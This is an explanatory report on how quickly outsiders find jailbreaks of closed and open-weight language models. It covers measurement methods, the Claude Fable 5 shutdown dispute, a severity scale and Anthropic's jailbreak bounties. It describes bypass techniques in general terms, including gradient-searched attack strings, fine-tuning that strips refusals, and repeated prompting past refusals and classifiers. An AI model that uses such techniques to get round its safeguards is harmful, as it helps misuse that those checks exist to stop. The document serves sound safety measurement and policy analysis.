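# How fast safety failures are found in closed and open-weight AI models, and what access to the weights adds

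## How a safety finding is counted and timed

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons or cyberattacks. Many also run a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. People outside these companies keep finding ways past both. Some are hobbyists who post their results online, some compete for prizes or bounties, and some work for government institutes or specialist firms that developers invite to test their models.

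How fast people find safety failures in AI models matters to a policy dispute. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download. Supporters of publication say it makes AI safer because more people can examine the models and report problems. Checking that claim requires establishing what counts as a finding, what the finder had access to, and how to time the search.

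### Closed and open-weight models

A language model consists largely of its weights, the many billions of numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's app or programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are closed, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them.

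A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it or roll it back when someone finds a safety failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which nobody could have recalled. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of one alleged, narrow flaw in its cyber safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic had restored the model worldwide by 3 July 2026, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

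None of this works once the weights have been released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, which hinders casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) a determined person can still get the model from somebody who saved or rehosted it. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Filters are separate from the model, so a user who runs the weights at home can leave them off. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but a user can undo it with further training. The developer also can no longer directly see how people use the model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it has only indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable hosted systems or modified copies on public sites.

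Released weights don't change, which helps anyone counting findings because other people can rerun an experiment years later. A hosted model version may be gone a week after someone finds a flaw in it, and then no one can repeat the test.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks are minor, producing a rude joke or a single answer that the model should have withheld. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies, who led such work at UK AISI, compares it to a recipe and, in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes it from a one-off case in which a model said something toxic.

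Counting universal jailbreaks requires a threshold for how many harmful requests a technique must work on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four closed models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted a technique as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear material, and hacking. A team that set the threshold at 50% would report more universal jailbreaks on the same models.

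### The many-eyes argument

The case for publication borrows an argument from open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond gave it its best-known form, Linus's Law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) quotes the longer version: with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

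In July 2026 a group of companies applied the idea to AI in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face signed at the start. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend and that Anthropic had not signed. Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models itself, makes a more guarded case in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), arguing that openness lets many people work on safety but that release is irreversible.

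Open-source software is a weaker precedent than it seems. Language models have recently begun finding vulnerabilities throughout old open-source code, and Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026) concludes that almost nobody had been looking, though anyone could have. Raymond also promised that bugs would be fixed, which applies poorly to AI. A programmer who finds a bug can usually point to the faulty lines and send a correction. Weights have no readable lines to correct, and even a good repair reaches only the users who choose to install it. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control the weights after release.

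A long list of flaws found in open models is not enough to show that public weights help more people find more flaws sooner, because outsiders also find flaws in closed models using only prompts. Timm and colleagues tried 500 hand-assembled jailbreaks against xAI's closed model Grok 4.5 through its API, and 385 of them were universal in at least one domain. Measuring what open weights add requires estimating what the same people would have found without them. Comparing open and closed models is an imperfect way to do this, since closed models may have more users, larger bounties and stronger safeguards, each of which changes the number of findings for reasons unrelated to the weights.

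### Levels of access

"With weights" and "without weights" are the ends of a scale, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some further abilities, such as seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, or training it further on one's own data. It also includes control over the raw format in which the model receives a conversation, which hosted services normally don't give users. White-box access means full access to the model's internals and freedom to retrain it in any way. The internals include its activations (the values it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (which show how a small change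 to the input or weights would change the output). Anyone with enough hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model from the day of release.

Charnock and colleagues want developers of closed models to give outside evaluators more than black-box access for tests, mostly before release, of whether a model could help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their main worry is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. A tester who can only send prompts tries a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at prompting. Word probabilities let the tester estimate how often a behaviour would occur without waiting for it to appear. Training the model further gives a better idea of the worst it could do. With full access, testers can change the model's activations to bring out behaviour that prompting missed, and they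 can look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues also argue that governments and customers have better reason to believe a company's safety claims if an independent party could check them.

They accept that this has drawbacks. An evaluator could leak secrets or use word probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, and supervising visitors takes staff time. They think developers can manage these risks with contracts and with interfaces that expose the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. Outside evaluators have limited time as well as limited access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

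The evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues write that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. They propose deep access for a few vetted people, whereas the many-eyes argument relies on large numbers of people. Publishing weights provides both, so the record of open models cannot by itself show which one accounts for the failures found. Experiments that give auditors different levels of access to the same model come closer to separating the two effects.

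### Three kinds of finding

The access a finder had may be more than the finding required. Many people who have a model's weights use them only to chat with it.

A prompt-only finding is a failure that someone found and reproduced with ordinary prompts. For example, in UK AISI's hacking tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times. They did not need the published weights to do this.

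A weight-aided finding is a failure that someone found using the weights or other internals and that can then be triggered with a prompt. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of text that defeats its refusals. Anyone can then paste that string into a chat window. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists GCG among transfer attacks, which are built on one model and used against another, possibly closed, model.

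A finding is weight-dependent if only someone who has the model's weights can produce or demonstrate the failure. The usual case is further training that removes a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified for that purpose.

These categories are not always distinct. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models through an API, and researchers have used that service to break safeguards without having the weights. The label "weight-aided" also records only how someone found a flaw, and prompts might have found the same flaw a little later. Automated search no longer requires gradients, since Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that Davies and others published in February 2026, works on black-box models.

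### Four measures of speed

The simplest measure is the number of days from a model's release to the first public jailbreak. It needs two dates and no cooperation from the developer. It ignores the jailbreak's severity, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing severity, although some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. It also leaves out jailbreaks reported privately, and it depends on how many people tried to find one. If two models are both jailbroken on release day, the measure does not distinguish the weaker one from the stronger one.

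The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure of difficulty. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), UK AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026. Such figures leave out the team's years of practice and private tools, and the institute itself regards attack time as a rough metric. It can mean elapsed hours or hours summed over several people. It also depends on what the developer shared, since OpenAI and Anthropic have at times given government testers details of their safeguards and their classifiers' scores, which an ordinary attacker would lack. When a team stops without finding a jailbreak, the hours show only how long it searched.

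Most academic papers report successes per attempt, or the attack success rate. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the figure is normally the share of harmful requests on which an attack worked, and papers differ in how many tries they allow per request. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One well-known study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, but it had allowed its method 392 responses per request and GCG only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unmodified harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak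 methods in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

The judge, usually another model that decides whether a response counts as harmful, adds error. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on exactly half of the requests. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Success rates are also a poor measure of effort. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), reporting them under a fixed cap on queries can obscure large differences in how much work the attacks took and what access the attackers had.

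Timm and colleagues measure the effort of finding a universal jailbreak in dollars, as the "cost to find one". They model an attacker who works through a pool of candidate jailbreaks, tests each on eight requests, drops those that fail on more than half, and runs the rest on about a hundred more to check whether they are universal. The cost is roughly the price of an attempt, times the attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates before one succeeds, with near-duplicates discounted so that ten variations on one trick do not count as ten. By this measure, random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that if one existed in a given domain, finding it this way would cost at least $14,200.

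These sums cover only API fees, not labour, for an attacker who already has the team's tools. They depend heavily on skill. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random candidates were universal, compared with 231 of 500 assembled by one experienced tester. The pool also excluded any method that adapts to the target's responses, so the "at least $14,200" figure does not apply to an attacker who uses one.

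The dollar figure is also a flawed way to compare closed and open models because it depends on the model's price. A long hacking test of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) cost UK AISI about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5, and the institute put the same run on DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. At those prices, an identical search for jailbreaks would cost roughly one-seventieth as much on the open model, even if its safeguards were equally strong.

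## Release-day jailbreaks from ChatGPT to Claude Fable 5

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and jailbreaks for it began spreading on Reddit and Discord that day. Hobbyists and security firms have claimed to break later closed models almost as quickly. They worked through the chat window or the API, so their findings are prompt-only. These cases give a first idea of how much scrutiny a model gets when no outsider has its weights.

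### The jailbreak forums of 2023

One Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months, which put it in the top 5% of forums on the site. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted in 14 forums, chat servers, websites and datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those sites had labelled 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

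Of the 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days and produced about nine each. The team grouped the prompts by similarity into 131 clusters, which they call communities. Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Discord and Reddit. From September, more than three quarters came from websites where people swap prompts.

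The team then tried the jailbreaks on six models, using questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Five of the jailbreaks had a success rate of 95% against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, on which about 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But after the team changed 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, their success rate on the new version rose from 48% to 86%.

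Dolly, a model with public weights, complied with about 86% of the prohibited requests without a jailbreak. Nobody needs to invent a jailbreak for such a model, so counting published jailbreaks would make it look safer than GPT-4.

Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI, to the developers of the three open models they tested, and to FlowGPT, the largest prompt-sharing website in their data. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which developed the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

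### GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A spokesperson said the model had first gone through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders tried to make it misbehave. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it within a day.

Two of the groups, from the security firms NeuralTrust and Tenable, reported getting instructions for a petrol bomb, NeuralTrust after three prompts and Tenable after four. The third, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6%, which rose to 57.1% when SPLX added its own basic safety instructions. All three firms sell security products or services and gain publicity from such announcements. The petrol bomb is also about the mildest weapon NeuralTrust and Tenable could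 have chosen, since histories and encyclopedias describe it.

Outsiders' first day of trying to break GPT-5 is hard to compare with OpenAI's 5,000 hours of testing. Five thousand hours is the work of 625 people for one eight-hour day, and far more people than that may have tried to break the model on its first day, though nobody recorded how many. The claims establish that outsiders with no special access could get at least some prohibited answers within 24 hours, but not that anyone had a universal jailbreak or that OpenAI's testers had missed the weakness.

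### What Anthropic knew before it released Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the best documented case because most of the people involved in its shutdown gave their own account of it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. The two differ mainly in the extra safeguards Anthropic added to Fable 5, which went to the public. Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software.

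According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, their cybersecurity safeguards start with a small detector that reads the model's activations on all traffic. When it flags a conversation, a second AI model reviews the exchange and either blocks it or lets it through. In most products, a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the system to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also ran 410 trials of a hacking benchmark without trying to evade the safeguards, which flagged 407 of the trials after an average of 27 turns.

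According to Anthropic's launch announcement, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But UK AISI found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. UK AISI called these results interim and warned that the time taken did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because the institute had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

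Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that narrower jailbreaks existed, and claimed publicly only that nobody had yet found a universal one. It wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Much of the later argument was about findings that fell short of a universal jailbreak.

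### From release to shutdown

Within about two days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny, who had made a similar claim about OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025, posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They also published what they said was the model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

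Anthropic rejected the claim in a reply to the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic's point about the source of the answers is plausible, because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to another model and a user could mistake that model's answers for Fable 5's. Screenshots can't settle the dispute, since they show chosen examples and not how often a method works.

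The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, accepted the claim and wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but added no evidence of his own. The bounty company 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, ran every jailbreak in its catalogue against Fable 5 on the first day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Claude Opus 4.7.

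Hall's figures suggest that Anthropic's safeguards were improving, but they are rough. 0DIN lost access before it had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum. Hall gives neither the size of the catalogue nor the severity of the 11. Researchers may also have developed many of the older jailbreaks on earlier Claude models, which would make those models look weaker than the new one. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a scanner for this kind of test.

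Anthropic and the news site Axios both trace the shutdown to a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing. None of the claims above led to it, although Hall attributes it to Pliny. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to say that its researchers had jailbroken the model and reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

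Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. The formal order, an export control directive, came shortly before 5:30 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. on 12 June, a little over three days after its release.

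### The dispute over severity

The Amazon report did not circulate publicly. The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic had shown her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about this code but complied with another, which was the kind of request programmers make every day. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to produce scripts that test whether a repair works.

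Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass. Defenders need a model to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she thought that any attempt to block this would make the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she considered the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts asked the government to rescind the order. Their support is weak evidence about the report, because Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read it. She was chosen by Anthropic and appears to have been the only outside expert who had read it.

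Anthropic first responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable 5 had found in the demonstration were minor, already known and ones that other public models could also find. The company complied with the order but argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

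Anthropic published its evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

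The government's side comes mostly from David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and noted that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

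Amazon's own worry was apparently narrower. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with it who said it centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use these programs to understand and repair vulnerabilities, but attackers can use them as a starting point. Semafor reported a further motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

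The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the model had produced with what other models could produce, and its case there is strong. Sacks was worried about what the same method might produce next, since only the safeguards kept Mythos from the public. Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle that question, because the Amazon researchers had tested flaws that every model could find. The results would have looked the same whether or not the method could also bring out the abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says that the method exposed no such abilities, and that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic describes no trial of the method on harder targets.

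### The new classifier

Anthropic resolved the dispute by blocking the behaviour anyway. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it off. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

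The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris had predicted this, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she complains that ordinary defensive work now ends up with a weaker model while attackers use open-weight and foreign models that find the same bugs. Anthropic's own tests support her last point. Kimi K2.7 had found the same bugs, so the new classifier made no difference to an attacker who wanted only those.

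Few jailbreak fixes have such a clear timeline. Anthropic had a working block less than three weeks after a private report, while a government and a large customer were pressing the company and its most valuable public model was offline. It could also apply the block to every user at once.

### Scoring jailbreaks by severity

The parties to the dispute meant very different things by "jailbreak". Besides universal jailbreaks, Anthropic recognises minor ones, which get a response that the safeguards block only out of caution, and narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. It classes every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

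Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a finer scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one before. A finding gets points on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores lowest when | Scores highest when |
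|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets or attack types it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | One technique works across many targets and tasks |
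| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

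The sum of the points sets a provisional level, which assessors can raise but never lower. They may raise it, for example, when one output is dangerous enough by itself or when the developer has no quick way to block the technique. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

That exception has a large effect on any count. On Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain because weaker models gave the same outputs. That would put it at the bottom of the scale, even though it was easy to use and caused the model's worldwide withdrawal. Pliny's examples would also be at the bottom if Anthropic is right that they contained only public information. Someone counting jailbreaks of Fable 5 in its first week could reasonably report more than a dozen, or possibly none if they included only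 those with a known score above zero.

The level of a jailbreak also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw. New open-weight models also lower the scores. Once anyone can download a model that does a task, getting a closed model to do it gives an attacker nothing new, so the jailbreak drops to the bottom of the scale even if nobody has fixed it.

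This makes the scale poorly suited to comparing closed and open models. An open-weight model that trails the best closed ones would seldom score highly for capability gain, no matter how easily people jailbroke it, because attackers already have other open models of similar ability. A low score for such a model would therefore be weak evidence of how well its safeguards work. The discoverability axis also distorts comparisons because the same jailbreak scores higher if its finder posts it on a forum than if they report it confidentially. For that reason alone, findings from private bounties will tend to look less severe than those from public communities.

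The scale is also limited to cybersecurity, and Anthropic calls it an early draft. Developers wrote it, and a developer scoring a jailbreak of its own product has an interest in a low score. The scale would probably not have settled the argument with Sacks, because its capability score depends on what a jailbreak has been shown to give an attacker. Assessors may raise a level, which could account for a concern like his, but they would have to choose to do so.

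### Claude Fable 5.1

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it began allowing any user to have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code and write inputs that demonstrate them, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic still blocks working exploits and searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code is missing and attackers have more to gain. Much of what Amazon had reported as a bypass in June was therefore permitted by September.

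The testing before this launch shows how much a count depends on such rules. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, each aimed at reproducing an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. Its testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 the model had answered only requests that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of them the testers got a working exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done the same without help, but it doesn't report testing this.

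Two other firms found less. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan asked the model 200 harmful or ambiguous questions and got useful information on two, both ambiguous.

Anthropic published these results on the day of release, so they cover only testers it had invited or hired. For Fable 5, the results also cover two months of public use after its return, when anyone could report a jailbreak through the bounty platform HackerOne. In June, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, it said that it had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The September statement is weaker because if specialists took months to build a universal jailbreak and then kept it confidential, it would score zero for discoverability and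 might not count as critical.

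## Bug bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outsiders who tested Claude Fable 5 before its release did so through a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws in its products. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks, mainly ones that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Bounties can yield better data than jailbreak forums because the company knows who took part, what they were trying to do and roughly how long they spent. Outsiders learn only what the company publishes, and while Anthropic has published a fair amount about its bounties, OpenAI has published almost nothing.

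### How a jailbreak bounty works

The company chooses a fixed set of questions that its model should refuse to answer, usually between five and ten. Participants look for one jailbreak that gets the model to answer all of them. In OpenAI's bounties, the jailbreak must be a single prompt that works from a clean chat. Someone who needs a different jailbreak for each question gets a smaller prize or none. A technique that worked on nine questions out of ten would pass the 75% threshold in FAR.AI's leaderboard but would not win the main prize here.

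The company also has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to be harmful. Anthropic asks a model without refusal training the same questions and lists the technical details that keep appearing in its answers. Another model then scores the participants' answers against that list. An answer counts as detailed enough if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose bug bounty participants from applicants and people they already trust, except in one challenge that Anthropic opened to the public. Top prizes have ranged from $15,000 to $50,000. OpenAI requires participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

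Participants find these failures using prompts alone, though they may know more than an ordinary attacker would. In Anthropic's first large test, the company told participants how its safeguards were designed and which of their answers had passed.

### Anthropic's invitation-only test

The safeguards in that test were Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of rules, called a constitution, for what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the rules to generate many example conversations, both harmless and harmful, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

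*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bug bounty that Anthropic ran with HackerOne to test prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. It counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report for getting the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

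Anthropic's headline figure for the effort is "over 3,000 hours", but Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs calibrated against a survey of participants. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the estimate too high.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. On a stricter test that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for these partial successes.

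One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. It did not count the report because the classifiers had worked, though that distinction would not have mattered to an attacker. A few months later, Anthropic wrote that it would recognise jailbreaks caused by such errors as legitimate vulnerabilities, so under its later policy the report might have counted against the prototype.

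The prototype was also unusable as a product, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The test showed that very strict classifiers could withstand a large group of paid testers for two months, but it gave less information about classifiers that customers would tolerate. The scoring was easy to exploit. Some of the highest-scoring reports relied on very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details, and Sharma and colleagues think many of these would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

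### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited anyone to try, putting a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Constitutional Classifiers online from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons in order. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. That count includes only people who passed the first question, so others may have tried and failed.

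Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight during the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. Valen Tagliabue was the first. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, had the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Hunter Senft-Grupp's was borderline because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and changes for some of the others. Andres Aldana also passed all eight. Anthropic decided to pay all four a total of $55,000.

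HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same totals and adds that the two finishers without a universal or borderline jailbreak used several separate jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which explains the protections for its first models that might help novices make such weapons, estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. A successful attack therefore took one person about a working week. The 3,700 hours also include the time of everyone who gave up early or got stuck.

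The winners' hours also make the lack of a universal jailbreak in the first five days less impressive. Somebody working seven hours a day would have needed almost five days to reach even the 33-hour minimum. If Anthropic had ended the challenge two days early, it would have reported no universal jailbreaks, and a longer challenge might have produced more of them.

Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants could have their answers graded immediately, as often as they liked, and those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker would have to find out whether instructions worked by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness.

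The winning answers were also less complete than those of an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions. Anthropic thinks this was largely because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so the gap may not show how much less complete a determined attacker's answers would be.

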